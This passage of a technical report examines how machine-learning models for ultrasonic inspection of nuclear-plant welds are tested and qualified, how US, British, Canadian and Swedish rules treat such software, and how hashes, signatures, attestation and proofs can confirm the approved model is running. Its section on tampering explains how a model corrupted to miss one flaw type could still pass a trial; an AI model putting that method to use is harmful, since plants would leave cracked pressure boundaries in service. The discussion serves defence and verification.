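Elen and colleagues scanned mock-ups of pipe-to-nozzle joints, most 12 to 14 inches in outside diameter and one 36 inches. Two joints had an extra layer of weld metal over the outside. Most of the flaws were thermal fatigue cracks running around the pipe, and a few were notches cut by electrical discharge. The team collected data from both sides of each weld, following the procedure that had produced Box's training data. They left out scans of cast stainless steel because no suitable procedure existed. The conditions therefore favoured the model, although the mock-ups contained few if any of the stress corrosion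 cracks that are a main concern in these welds.

A highly certified ultrasonic inspector compared each of Box's indications with the known flaws. The first indication of each flaw counted as a detection, and an indication where there was no flaw counted as a false call. The inspector rejected repeated indications of the same flaw and indications with zero size, so these did not affect the score. In one example, Box produced six indications for two flaws. Two were detections, three were repeats and one had zero size. Box's location data was too limited for the team to automatically score the overlap between each indication and the flaw.

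The version that PNNL received in April 2025 produced these results:

| Measure | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate, or recall | 92.5% (0.93) | Share of flaws that Box found |
| Missed flaws | 3 | Flaws without any indication |
| Precision | 0.44 | Share of Box's scored calls that were real flaws |
| Accuracy | 0.42 | Correct calls as a share of all calls and misses |
| False call probability | 44% | No formula given |

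Box missed three flaws and had a detection rate of 92.5 percent, so it found 37 of the 40 flaws in the test. Its precision implies that it also made 47 or 48 false calls. Elen and colleagues give 95 percent bounds of about 81 and 99 percent for the detection rate, so the result doesn't establish that Box finds 90 percent of such flaws. To establish that with three misses, the test would have needed 76 flaws.

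Box's accuracy figure looks poor because it doesn't count the metal that Box correctly left unflagged. The figure for the network that missed every flawed image does count such metal, and it is higher. Accuracy is therefore a bad basis for comparing inspection models or accepting one.

The false call probability is harder to interpret. If it were the share of Box's calls that were false, it would be 1 minus the precision, or 56 percent. Elen and colleagues describe it only as the likelihood of incorrectly identifying flaws. They may have used the definition that Meyer and Holmes set out in PNNL's earlier guidance. This divides the undamaged part of the weld into imaginary lengths called blank grading units, and then

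false call probability = false calls ÷ blank grading units

Two false calls in seven blank units would give a false-call probability of 29 percent. Meyer and Holmes also give a formula that treats false calls as random events along the weld, 1 − exp(−*λL*), where *λ* is the number of false calls per unit of length and *L* is the length of a grading unit. This formula gives 25 percent for the same example.

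If PNNL used the simpler formula for Box, 44 percent would mean 47 false calls in about 107 blank units. Someone may instead have entered the precision, which is also 0.44, in the wrong place. Even if the definition is right, the figure means little without the length of the units. PARENT used units of about 25 mm, the average length of its flaws plus a tolerance. With units four times as long, the same number of false calls would make the simple ratio four times as large.

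Precision has a different weakness because it depends on how many flaws the specimens contain, and the mock-ups had many. In a plant weld with no flaws, every call would be false and the precision would be zero, however well the model worked. The number of false calls per metre of weld would be more useful for a plant.

Elen reports that the version PNNL received in mid-2025 found all 40 flaws, but with a higher false call rate. That score would support a detection rate of at least 92.8 percent with 95 percent confidence, if the flaws were a fair sample and the developers had learned nothing from the first test. The new version may have been better at recognising flaws, but lowering the old version's decision threshold could have produced the same pattern. PNNL would need to compare the two versions at the same false call rate to distinguish these explanations.

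### Saw cuts and cracks

The network that missed every flawed image had been trained on saw cuts in a plate. *An Assessment of Machine Learning Applied to Ultrasonic Nondestructive Evaluation* reports several tests with the same plate and the same pipe joint, which contained three cracks. The results suggest that the difference between saw cuts and cracks does not fully explain the network's failure.

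| Conditions | Flawed images flagged | Unflawed images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Same preprocessing and probe as in training | 31% | 8% |
| No adjustment for the instrument's gain | 15% | 0% |
| No cropping of surface noise and repeated echoes | 0% | 0% |
| A probe that sends a different type of sound wave | 0% | 0% |
| Same conditions as the first row, with a second plate of saw cuts added to the training data | 95% | 50% |

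The first four rows come from the same trained network. It found some of the cracks, but none when one preprocessing step was left out. Elen and colleagues do not say which conditions produced their result of zero, but it matches the results without cropping and with the other probe.

The network did much better on another pipe, where it flagged 83 to 100 percent of the images of each of three thermal fatigue cracks. Training on saw cuts can therefore help a network detect cracks. In the difficult joint, the cracks were on the far side of the weld from the probe, so the sound had to cross the weld metal, which weakens and distorts it. The cracks were also fairly small. Adding the second plate raised detection sharply, but the network then also flagged half of the images of undamaged material.

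The researchers describe their data set as small and say that the results need confirmation. Three cracks are too few to establish a detection rate. But the tests do show that a qualification result covers a particular combination of probe, preprocessing and model, so a plant that changes any of these can't assume that the result still holds.

### Tampering before and after the trial

Qualification measures how one version of an algorithm performs on a sample of flaws. It doesn't by itself test for tampering, although a trial may expose an altered model if the alteration makes the model miss one of those flaws.

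A model that someone has corrupted to miss one type of flaw can have a good chance of passing. If that type makes up 2 percent of the flaws the inspection could meet, a random sample of 29 flaws has a 56 percent chance of containing none of that type. A model that detects every other type would then find 29 out of 29. The statistical bound would still be correct, because a 2 percent miss rate is well below 9.8 percent, but in a plant with that type of flaw, the model would miss every instance of it.

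Deliberate tampering also breaks the assumption of random sampling. A bound on the average miss rate does not protect against someone who chooses which flaws the model will miss, especially if that person has some idea of what the trial contains. Keeping the blind trial's contents secret therefore helps against tampering as well as overfitting, although ENIQ gives only overfitting as the reason for secrecy.

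Once a model has passed, the certificate for the equipment and procedure can remain valid indefinitely under ENIQ's general methodology, unless the equipment, the procedure or a mandatory code changes. The qualification body must assess any technical changes, but this works only if somebody reports or notices them. Under Recommended Practice 13, a model is expected to perform the same in the plant as it did in the trial, which is a fair expectation if the software stays the same.

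The guidance on the technical justification calls for evidence of version control but doesn't mention a hash of the model file. A qualification body could follow the guidance, test a model that finds every flaw, and still not record a hash of the files it tested.

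## What do present rules require of inspection software?

No American rule deals specifically with AI models that read inspection data. Muhlheim, Ramuhalli and colleagues (2023), in *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria Applicable to the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, found that the American framework did not explicitly address AI. Plants have to apply older rules on inspection, quality assurance and cybersecurity in Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR). The requirements for a model therefore depend on what the plant uses it for and how important that use is to safety.

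| Requirement | Does it reach a contractor's laptop? | Does it reach a vendor's cloud? | Does it demand proof of the software's identity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 CFR 50.55a and the ASME code | Yes, if the model is part of the required inspection | Yes, on the same condition | No, although the plant must follow the qualified procedure |
| 10 CFR 50 Appendix B (quality assurance) | Yes, through the plant's quality programme and contracts | Yes, through its controls on purchased services | Not explicitly |
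| Commercial-grade dedication | Yes, if a safety-related inspection relies on software from an ordinary commercial supplier | Yes, but later updates are hard to control | Only if the buyer decides to verify identity |
| 10 CFR 73.54 (cybersecurity) | Only if the laptop could affect a protected function or connects to protected equipment | Probably not | No, but it requires protection of software integrity on the systems it covers |

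### The inspection rule

10 CFR 50.55a makes the ASME code legally binding. The latest edition of Section XI that the NRC has adopted is from 2021, according to the July 2026 text of the rule in eCFR's *Codes and standards*. The rule also incorporates code cases, which are supplements or alternatives to the main code. One covers the upper heads of pressurised water reactors, and another covers welds made with certain nickel alloys in piping and vessel nozzles. EPRI and Trueflaw have developed models for both kinds of inspection.

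The rule regulates the examination, so if an AI model is part of the qualified procedure, the plant has to use it as qualified, whether it runs on a laptop or in the cloud. A procedure qualified under Appendix VIII lists its essential variables, such as the make and model of the instrument, and changing one beyond its permitted range requires a new demonstration. Replacing the AI model without approval would therefore break the rule. But the rule doesn't specify how a plant should verify which AI model is running, so a version number in the inspection record might be all an inspector sees.

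When a model only backs up the official inspection, the conventional analysis already satisfies the code, so 50.55a places few requirements on the model. This is the case at the three US plants that use the head-penetration model for oversight.

A plant that wants formal credit for a model can already ask the NRC to authorise an alternative to the inspection requirements under paragraph (z) of the rule. It must show either that the alternative provides an acceptable level of quality and safety, or that following the normal requirement would cause hardship without a compensating gain. This is probably the most direct route to formal credit while the code does not address machine learning. The NRC could require proof of the model's identity as a condition of approval.

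### Quality assurance

Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50 has governed quality assurance at American nuclear plants since 1970. It covers the design, manufacture, construction and operation of equipment that prevents or limits accidents (copy on CustomsMobile). Its 18 criteria apply to activities as well as equipment, and Criterion IX requires qualified people and procedures for special processes, including nondestructive testing.

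A plant may delegate this work to contractors but remains responsible for it. Criterion VII also requires controls on purchased services, including those of subcontractors. Appendix B therefore applies, through the chain of contracts, to inspection software on a contractor's laptop or in a vendor's cloud, even though the NRC does not license the vendor.

The criteria's provisions on identification are dated. Criterion VIII requires plants to identify materials, parts and components, for example by heat, part or serial number, so that nobody uses the wrong one. Criterion XII requires control and calibration of measuring and test equipment. Criterion XVII lists the minimum contents of an inspection record, including the inspector or data recorder, the type of observation and the result, but doesn't mention the software that helped produce the result. A plant could reasonably apply all of these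 criteria to a model by recording its hash and checking it before each inspection, but their wording doesn't require this.

ASME's NQA-1 standard gives more detailed quality-assurance requirements, including configuration control for software, which means tracking each version and authorising changes. The standard can bind a plant that has committed to it in its quality programme. Configuration control helps guard against mistakes, but it offers less protection against someone who alters the software and leaves the version label unchanged.

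### Commercial-grade dedication

Many software companies have no quality programme that meets Appendix B. A plant can still use their products for safety-related work through commercial-grade dedication, which 10 CFR Part 21 defines. The dedicating entity, which may be the buyer or another organisation, identifies the product's critical characteristics, the properties it needs to perform its safety function, and verifies them by inspection, testing or analysis. It may also survey the supplier, make checks during production or review the product's past performance. NEI, the US nuclear industry's trade association, notes that plants and suppliers already use dedication to accept items from companies certified to ISO 9001, a general quality standard.

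Part 21 treats safety-related inspection and testing services as basic components, which need either an Appendix B programme or dedication. An inspection company could buy a model and use it as a tool within a service that its own quality programme covers. The plant might then never dedicate the model separately, and would depend on how well the inspection company had checked it.

The critical characteristics of an inspection model would presumably include its ability to detect flaws of a given size. They could also include the hash of the model file, the decision threshold and the versions of the supporting libraries. If the buyer verifies only detection performance, dedication repeats part of qualification and provides little evidence of whether the model was later replaced.

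Cloud software adds a difficulty because the vendor never hands over a fixed copy and can update the service after the buyer has tested it. Dedication would mean little unless the contract prohibits unannounced changes and gives the buyer a way to check for them. The ML Box avoids part of this problem because its model runs on a physical device at the plant.

### Cybersecurity

10 CFR 73.54 requires power plants to defend against cyberattacks on digital systems associated with safety, security and emergency preparedness. It also covers supporting equipment whose compromise would harm those functions. Each plant must analyse its systems, identify which ones need protection, and prevent attacks on them that would damage the integrity of data or software.

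Of the four requirements, this rule comes closest to demanding unaltered software. It does not prescribe hashes or signatures, although NRC guidance includes controls for detecting unauthorised changes. A plant could also restrict access to a computer carefully and still have no evidence that it received the right model.

It is uncertain whether the rule covers an inspection computer. The ML Box reads a file and writes a report but doesn't control a pump or a valve, so a plant could argue that compromising it would not directly affect a safety function. The opposing argument is that a model made to miss cracks could leave a damaged pressure boundary in service, which is a safety consequence even if it takes years to appear. The first reading seems more natural for a rule about plant systems, but it leaves out a computer whose output may determine whether anyone examines a crack. A contractor's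 laptop would fall under the plant's controls more clearly if it connected to protected equipment. A vendor's cloud is further removed from those controls, and the plant would have to set most of the cloud's security terms by contract.

Muhlheim and colleagues argue that AI in a plant must meet the requirements for instrumentation and control systems because it runs on a digital platform. Their argument is persuasive for a model that takes live signals from the reactor, but much less so for one that reads stored ultrasonic files during an outage.

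### Changes under Executive Order 14300

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directs the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. By late 2026 the order had led to many proposals but no change in how the four requirements apply to inspection software. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) describes a rule completed in October as the first major change to reactor regulations under the order. The rule concerns evidence from government demonstration reactors, not inspections.

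Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives the expected dates of the rules still to come, as of 1 September:

| Proposal | Requirement affected | Expected final date |
|---|---|---|
| Modernizing Security Requirements | Cybersecurity and other security rules | 12 January 2027 |
| 2023 edition of the ASME code | 50.55a | 20 January 2027 |
| Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices | 50.55a and quality assurance | 26 February 2027 |
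| Regulatory Enhancements for Reactor Licensing, Decommissioning, and Operational Oversight | Part 21, among others | 31 March 2027 |

The ASME update is a regular adoption of a newer code edition and is not labeled in the timeline as part of the executive order. The last proposal affects Part 21, according to the Health Physics Society's *NRC Proposed Rules* (2026).

The licensing proposal matters most for software suppliers. NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would create Appendix T, a voluntary alternative to Appendix B for applicants that meet certain conditions. Quality requirements would be stricter for items more important to safety, and the NRC would stop overseeing suppliers where it considered that appropriate. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026) describes the option as mainly for repeated reactor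 construction, so inspections at existing plants may change little. If the option did apply to an AI supplier, the utility's own checks would matter more.

The same proposal would allow plants to request alternatives to every part of 50.55a. This would change little for inspection models, because plants can already request alternatives to inspection requirements. Another part of the proposal would let plants change some safety-analysis methods without prior NRC review if they have an approved programme for verifying and validating their models. The NRC would then review the programme instead of each model. This provision is for modelling and simulation, and extending it to flaw detection would fit poorly with qualification, which approves one fixed version.

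NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposes moving from prescriptive to performance-based security rules, including those for cybersecurity. At the same time, the NRC released a draft revision of its main cybersecurity guide for power reactors (NRC, *Draft Regulatory Guides*, 2026). A performance-based rule could accept hashes, signatures or some other method of protecting software, but it could also give plants more room to decide that inspection software needs no such protection.

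### The NRC's gap analysis

In June 2023, the NRC began reviewing how its existing framework applies to AI. The review covered the NRC's regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways of meeting the regulations, to find places where the use of AI might require new or revised guidance. The non-profit Southwest Research Institute wrote the resulting report, according to Nuclear Engineering International, and it came out in October 2024. According to the NRC's summary, the report concluded that the framework was generally sufficient but needed clarification in some areas.

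That summary uses the term "super intelligence". An executive order of 29 September 2026 led the agency to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, in its communications. NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that both terms refer to the same technologies.

The review found potential gaps in 71 guides. Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, lists eight categories:

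1. Implied manual actions
2. Special computations
3. Preoperational and initial testing programmes that may omit AI
4. Habitability conditions under autonomous operations
5. Periodic testing, monitoring, surveillance and reporting
6. Software for critical applications
7. Radiation safety support
8. Miscellaneous matters, including training and human factors engineering

Lamb's *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence* describes the sixth category as updates to software guides for risks specific to AI. The category therefore covers guidance that may need revising and doesn't set requirements for any program. Many of the NRC's software guides concern digital safety systems inside the plant, so revising them would not necessarily help with a contractor's analysis software. The fifth category may be closer to in-service inspection.

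Southwest Research Institute made six recommendations. Four were for guidance on data quality, testing that covers rare events, fail-safe design, and testing and documenting computations and predictions. The other two were to study other federal agencies' work and to run a pilot programme. Testing for rare events is directly relevant because cracks are rare in inspection data. None of the six specifically addresses how to prove that the version in use is the one that was tested.

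An NRC working group then considered nine ways to respond. It preferred various kinds of guidance, from a desk guide for staff to a regulatory guide covering all AI. Its least preferred options included new rulemaking, relying on existing AI standards and changing nothing. In September 2025 the group recommended that each technical area choose its own form of guidance. Dennis acknowledges that, without guidance, applicants and reviewers have difficulty judging whether an application is complete. A utility seeking approval for an inspection model would face that difficulty now.

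### ASME's work on machine learning

*NDE-related Action Items* (Orihuela and Swain, 2025) describes two proposed changes to ASME Section XI that were in progress in January 2025. One would add definitions of "algorithm", "assisted data analysis", "autonomous data analysis" and "machine learning" to the glossary. The other would revise Article VIII-4200, currently titled "Computerized System Algorithms", to cover the use and qualification of machine learning. Neither had a ballot date at the time.

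The need is becoming more pressing. Elen, Prowant and colleagues reported in June 2025 that machine-learning systems were close to being able to pass performance demonstrations for ultrasonic inspection. At its January 2026 meeting with industry, the NRC listed an ASME code update and a presentation titled "NRC Perspective on Implementing Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Nondestructive Examinations". The title shows that implementation was under discussion, but not what the NRC would require.

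ASME's approval would not bind plants immediately. The NRC expects to adopt the 2023 edition in January 2027, more than three years after its publication. If the machine-learning changes appeared in a 2027 edition and adoption took equally long, they would enter the federal rule in about 2030 or 2031. A code case could be faster. NRC (2025) announced a rule that allows plants to use a group of new ASME code cases without extra conditions, and the guide listing them is now part of 50.55a. Because using these cases is voluntary, this route could permit AI-assisted analysis before it could impose common requirements on it.

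### Britain, Canada and Sweden

British regulation leaves more for the operator to justify. Condition 28, a standard condition of each nuclear site licence, requires adequate arrangements for examining, inspecting, maintaining and testing equipment that may affect safety. The operator has to justify these arrangements to the Office for Nuclear Regulation. An operator that relied on an inspection model could include hashes and version checks in its justification, and the regulator could object if they were missing.

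The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission also regulates through licences, but its licences refer to national standards, including one on periodic inspection of CANDU reactors, the country's heavy-water design. This makes Canada's approach closer to the American one, where the regulator gives legal force to an engineering standard. Updating the Canadian standard could create a common requirement for software identity, whereas in Britain each operator could meet the same aim in its own way.

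The two regulators and the NRC published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, in September 2024. It offers principles to use while agreed standards are lacking and does not change the law in any of the three countries. According to *Artificial Intelligence Preparedness* (Dennis, 2025), the joint paper's approach starts by classifying an AI system by how serious its failure would be and how autonomous it is. The principles cover established safety and security engineering, human and organisational factors, the system's architecture, management over its lifetime, and documentation. MeriTalk reports that the regulators also call for continuous monitoring and data integrity.

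An inspection model that decides which 2 percent of the data an analyst sees would have limited autonomy, but its failure could be serious. The paper's approach would therefore support stricter controls than the phrase "assisted analysis" might suggest. Lifetime management and documentation could include proof of which version is running, but under a general principle the plant and regulator decide what proof is enough.

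The NRC is also working with French and German organisations on AI, but that project concerns software that analyses text, such as reports of events at plants.

Sweden has gone furthest in practice. It requires an independent qualification body to assess inspection systems. The announcements credit the Ringhals qualification to this body, the Swedish Qualification Centre, rather than to the plant's regulator, the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority. EPRI reports that a regulator, which it does not name, took part in discussions during the model's development. Ringhals is therefore evidence that a regulated European plant can use a qualified model, but not that its regulator approved the model directly. The utility, the inspection company and the qualification body are largely responsible for linking the certificate to the software in use.

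## Can a user confirm that the approved files are the ones running?

A qualification certificate can be tied to particular software by including a hash of the files that the qualification body tested. A nuclear utility that can read the files on an inspection computer can recompute the hash and see whether it matches. The comparison takes little effort and is very reliable, but it only covers stored files and doesn't prove that the computer used them to analyse the plant's data.

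### How a hash works

SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 digits and letters. It pads the file, splits it into 512-bit blocks and mixes each block in turn into a running 256-bit value, using 64 steps of additions, shifts and logical operations per block.

Suppose a settings file contains only one character, the decision threshold. Raising the threshold from 3 to 4, as in the earlier example, gives an unrelated hash:

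| Contents of the file | First 16 characters of the SHA-256 hash |
|---|---|
| 3 | 4e07408562bedb8b |
| 4 | 4b227777d4dd1fc6 |

*Hash Functions*, a page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists three properties a sound hash function needs. It must be infeasible to find an input that produces a given hash (preimage resistance), a second input with the same hash as a given input (second-preimage resistance), or any two different inputs that share a hash (collision resistance).

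Someone who wants to replace an approved model without changing the hash has to find a different file with the same hash. A dishonest supplier has an easier task because it can prepare both files in advance. It needs only a collision between a good model, which it submits for qualification, and a bad one, which it delivers to the plant. Finding a SHA-256 collision by trial and error takes about 2^128 attempts.

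### Is SHA-256 still sound?

Nobody has published a collision for the full function. In *Free State Words, Claws and Lists*, Porechna, Benisek and colleagues (2026) describe an attack on a version reduced from 64 steps to 39. They estimate that it would take about 2^98.7 computations, or some 16,000 years at a billion billion computations a second. They have not run the attack at full scale, and they write that the full versions of this hash family "retain a substantial security margin".

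That margin shrank in 2026, when researchers extended the best collision attacks to 39 steps after more than a decade at 31. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, the cryptographer JP Aumasson (2026) is confident that AI will not break ciphers of a broadly similar design. His evidence concerns the AES cipher, where an Anthropic model improved an attack on 7 of the 10 rounds but found no attack on the full version.

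SHA-256 is therefore a sound choice today, and NIST allows US federal agencies to use it wherever they need a secure hash. A certificate may have to last for many years, so a qualification body could record a second hash from the SHA-3 family, which has a different design. NIST recommends SHA-3 or SHA-2, the family that includes SHA-256, as a replacement for SHA-1, an older function that it has retired.

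### Digital signatures

A hash identifies a file but not the person who endorsed it. A digital signature adds that in three steps:

1. The signer generates two linked keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the other.
2. The signer computes the file's hash and combines it with the private key to produce the signature.
3. The recipient computes the hash of the file that arrived and uses the public key to check that the signature fits it.

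A supplier's signature doesn't show that a model is the approved version. Suppliers may sign every release, so an outdated model and a newer, unqualified one could both pass a signature check. The two Trueflaw versions that PNNL tested could both have carried valid signatures. The qualification body's signature on the approved version's hash would be more useful, because the body would sign only what it had approved.

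Some signature methods are now in doubt. Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but the statement doesn't name the affected algorithms. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the US National Security Agency (NSA) has urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers, though officials see no immediate threat.

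In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers that 256-bit elliptic curves, including P-256 and Ed25519, are broken or much weaker than experts had thought. Both are common in digital signatures. Valsorda bases this inference on the NSA's list of methods to look for. The NSA has not confirmed it, but other organisations are already moving away from P-256. Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys on 15 March 2027, according to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026).

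A qualification body that starts signing hashes now should avoid these curves. Valsorda recommends ML-DSA, a post-quantum standard from NIST, with 3072-bit RSA or the P-384 curve as stopgaps. ML-DSA relies on mathematical structures called lattices, and Anthropic published a new attack on some lattice problems in November 2026. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, concludes that the attack falls far short of compromising the current standards. CIRG still advises designing systems so that users can replace a scheme quickly. NIST's migration plan, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), has a separate heading for code signing.

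Signatures can also use only hash functions. Ben-Sasson, who heads a company that relies on hash-based cryptography, argues in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* (2026) that it has less of the regular structure that AI is good at exploiting. NIST's hash-based signature standard, SLH-DSA, is slow to sign and produces large signatures, but this would hardly matter to a body that signs a few packages a year.

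### Checking a package before an outage

Suppose a qualification body is about to test a supplier's inspection model. It could record the approved version, and the utility could check it, as follows:

1. The body makes a manifest, which lists every file in the package with its SHA-256 hash.
2. It computes the hash of the manifest, which gives one value for the whole package.
3. It runs the trial on these files and recomputes the hashes afterwards, in case something changed during the trial.
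4. It prints the single value on the certificate and sends the manifest straight to the utility, not through the supplier.
5. Before the outage, an engineer at the utility connects the inspection computer's drive to a separate, trusted computer that can read the drive but not write to it. The engineer recomputes the hashes and rebuilds the manifest.
6. The engineer compares the new manifest's hash with the value on the certificate.

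If the values differ, the manifest shows which file differs. After the one-character change to the settings file, that file's hash would begin with 4b22 instead of 4e07, and every other line would match. The engineer would know that the settings had changed but not who changed them or why.

A mismatch can occur without tampering, since programs often rewrite log files and time stamps in normal use. The body should leave such files out of the package after confirming that they can't affect the results.

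The supplier doesn't have to reveal its weights for this check, because a hash identifies an encrypted model file as well as an unencrypted one, provided every customer receives the same encrypted file. But the utility needs the right to read the drive, and for a sealed device, the utility's contract may have to state that right explicitly.

### What the package must contain

The check covers only the files in the manifest, which should include everything that can affect what the analyst sees:

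- The weights and the architecture.
- The preprocessing code and its settings.
- The decision thresholds and other configuration, including any rules for merging or discarding flags.
- The supporting libraries, the program that runs the model, the operating system and the hardware drivers.
- The program that writes the report, because it could leave out a region that the model had flagged.

Software often loads components from elsewhere on the computer, so a list of files in the model's folder can easily be incomplete. It is simpler to hash an exact image of the whole system drive and keep logs and inspection data on a second drive. Every security update then changes the hash, but a computer that never connects to a network can more safely go without updates between qualifications.

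### Where the check stops

The recorded hash may be wrong. The body might have hashed a different copy from the one it tested, or somebody might have altered the list later. If the supplier provides both the model and the expected hash, a match shows only that the two agree. The reliability of the check therefore depends on who keeps the list of hashes.

On a compromised computer, the program that computes the hash could display the expected value regardless of what the drive contained. Reading the drive from a separate computer avoids this problem, as long as that computer is trustworthy.

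A correct hash verifies only the stored file, but the inspection uses the model in the computer's memory. The software might run another copy, or someone might change the files after the check. Restarting the computer from the checked drive and then sealing it makes both less likely. A second check after the outage would catch a change that was still in place, but not one that someone had reversed.

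A match also says nothing about quality, or about tampering before the body tested the model.

### SolarWinds

The best-known case of malicious software with a valid signature involves SolarWinds, whose Orion software helps organisations manage their computer networks. Attackers broke into the system that SolarWinds used to build Orion and inserted hidden code during the build. SolarWinds signed the finished updates as usual and began distributing them in March 2020. It later told the US securities regulator that fewer than 18,000 customers might have installed an affected version. The attackers exploited only a small share of them, including about nine US federal agencies.

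The security company FireEye discovered the code in December 2020 while investigating a breach of its own network. Signature checks had not detected it because the code was already in the software when SolarWinds signed it. A customer who compared an update with the supplier's hash would have found a match.

A nuclear plant using a frozen model can detect an altered version more easily than Orion customers could, since they expected regular updates and had no independently tested version to compare them with. The plant expects no updates, so any new version would fail the comparison with the qualification body's hash, even with a valid signature. But this check only detects changes made after qualification, so it would miss an earlier attack on the supplier's build system.

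For conventional software, an independent party can guard against this by building the program from its source code and comparing the two builds bit by bit. The equivalent for a neural network would be to repeat the training, but training on graphics processors often gives slightly different weights each time, so the results may not match even if everyone is honest.

### Signing standards and bills of materials

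The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released the first full version of a model-signing tool in 2025. The tool hashes every file in a model's folder, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest, much as in the example above. Using a common format takes little effort and saves each plant from inventing its own, but someone still has to decide who should sign and what the folder should contain. Popular open-source signing tools have used P-256 keys by default, so a plant that adopts one should check which kind of key the tool uses.

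A software bill of materials lists a product's components, with their versions and suppliers. A US executive order promoted these lists in 2021, after the SolarWinds attack. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, can also describe AI models and their training data. If someone discovers a flaw in a library, a plant with such lists can quickly find which inspection computers use that library.

The list is still only the supplier's account of its product. It would not have exposed the SolarWinds attack, because the hidden code was inside one of the company's own components.

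### Hardware attestation

Attestation addresses the gap between stored files and loaded ones. Many computers have a security chip with a register that software can add to but can't set to a chosen value. As the computer starts, each program computes the hash of the next one, *h*, before handing over control. The chip then updates the register *r* as follows, where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two values end to end:

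*r*(new) = H(*r*(old) ‖ *h*)

The final value depends on every component and on the order in which the computer loaded them. To check it, the utility sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs that number together with the register's value, and the utility compares that value with the one from the approved setup. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old signed response.

This measurement often ends once the operating system has started. The supplier would have to extend it to the model, its settings and its libraries. Otherwise, a computer could pass attestation and then load the wrong model. Attestation may also miss changes made in memory after loading. Many existing chips sign with P-256 or 2048-bit RSA. The NSA's advisory leaves P-256 off its approved list and accepts 2048-bit RSA only for some older systems.

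Cloud providers offer a related technology called a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that the provider's own staff should be unable to read or alter. It can produce signed reports of what it has loaded. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) reports that using one on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre graphics processor, reduces throughput by 2.9 percent with 64 requests at once and 15.4 percent with a single request. These figures are for language models, but even a 15 percent slowdown would hardly matter for an inspection model that takes under a minute per file. The need for trust is a larger drawback. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) points out that users have to rely on the chip's manufacturer and on the design of the protected environment.

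### Records of training

A provenance record describes how a model's weights were produced. It can include hashes of the training data, the code version, the settings, the random seeds and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. In EPRI's 2022 field trial, such a record would have identified the three files the team added when it retrained the model on site. If the developer deposits each entry with an outside party during training, the developer can't later change the record without being detected.

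An auditor can test part of the record by repeating the training between two checkpoints and comparing the result. Xia and colleagues say this takes little computation, but it gives statistical, not cryptographic, assurance. The auditor also has to tolerate small rounding differences, which could mask a small alteration.

Cryptographic proofs can also cover how a network was trained. VeriDP, a system reviewed by Xia and colleagues, proves that each training step followed a declared method for protecting privacy. For networks with up to 11.2 million parameters, generating the proof takes between 0.34 and 8.5 seconds per training example on one processor core. At the slower rate, proving the training of a network on 10,000 images with 50 passes through the data would take about 49 days. That might be acceptable for a model that a plant will use for years, but the proof would not show that the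 images were labeled correctly.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A supplier may be unwilling to let anyone see its weights. With a zero-knowledge proof, it can still prove that a particular model produced a particular output. The supplier first publishes a commitment to the weights, a short value that it can't later match to different ones. The qualification body could record this value in place of a hash. Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (2026), in *zkComposer*, explain how the proof works in a common family of systems:

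1. The supplier writes the model's calculation as equations between whole numbers, using arithmetic modulo a large prime.
2. It runs the model on the user's data and keeps every intermediate value.
3. It proves that the equations hold, working back layer by layer from the output to the input data and the committed weights.
4. The user checks the proof without seeing the weights.

Most of the computation in a neural network is adding up products. A method called sumcheck lets the supplier prove that a long sum is correct without the user having to add it up. For example, the supplier might claim that the four values of *h*(*x*, *y*) = *x* + 2*y* + 3*xy*, with *x* and *y* each set to 0 or 1, add up to 9.

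The supplier first adds up the values over *y* and sends the result, 5*x* + 2. The user checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are 2 and 7, add up to 9. The user then picks a random number for *x*, say 4, for which the expression gives 22. The supplier sends *h*(4, *y*) = 4 + 14*y*, and the user checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are 4 and 18, add up to 22. Finally, the user picks a random *y*, say 3, and confirms that 4 + 14*y* and *h*(4, *y*) both equal 46.

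A supplier that claimed a wrong total would have to send a wrong expression in some round. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so a random choice among billions of numbers almost always exposes the error. A sum of 2^*n* terms needs only *n* rounds, so checking is much faster than repeating the calculation.

The proof covers only the steps in the equations, so the equations must include the preprocessing and the threshold unless the utility carries out those steps itself. The model must also work in whole numbers, but most models use decimals. Converting a model changes its results slightly, so the converted model would need qualification.

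### What the proofs cost

Proving a model's output takes far longer than computing it. Sanjaya and colleagues measured 147.7 seconds to prove an output that GPT-2, a small language model, computed in 0.095 seconds. Their own method, which splits the proof into parts that run in parallel, was up to 3.25 times as fast as an earlier system on three image networks.

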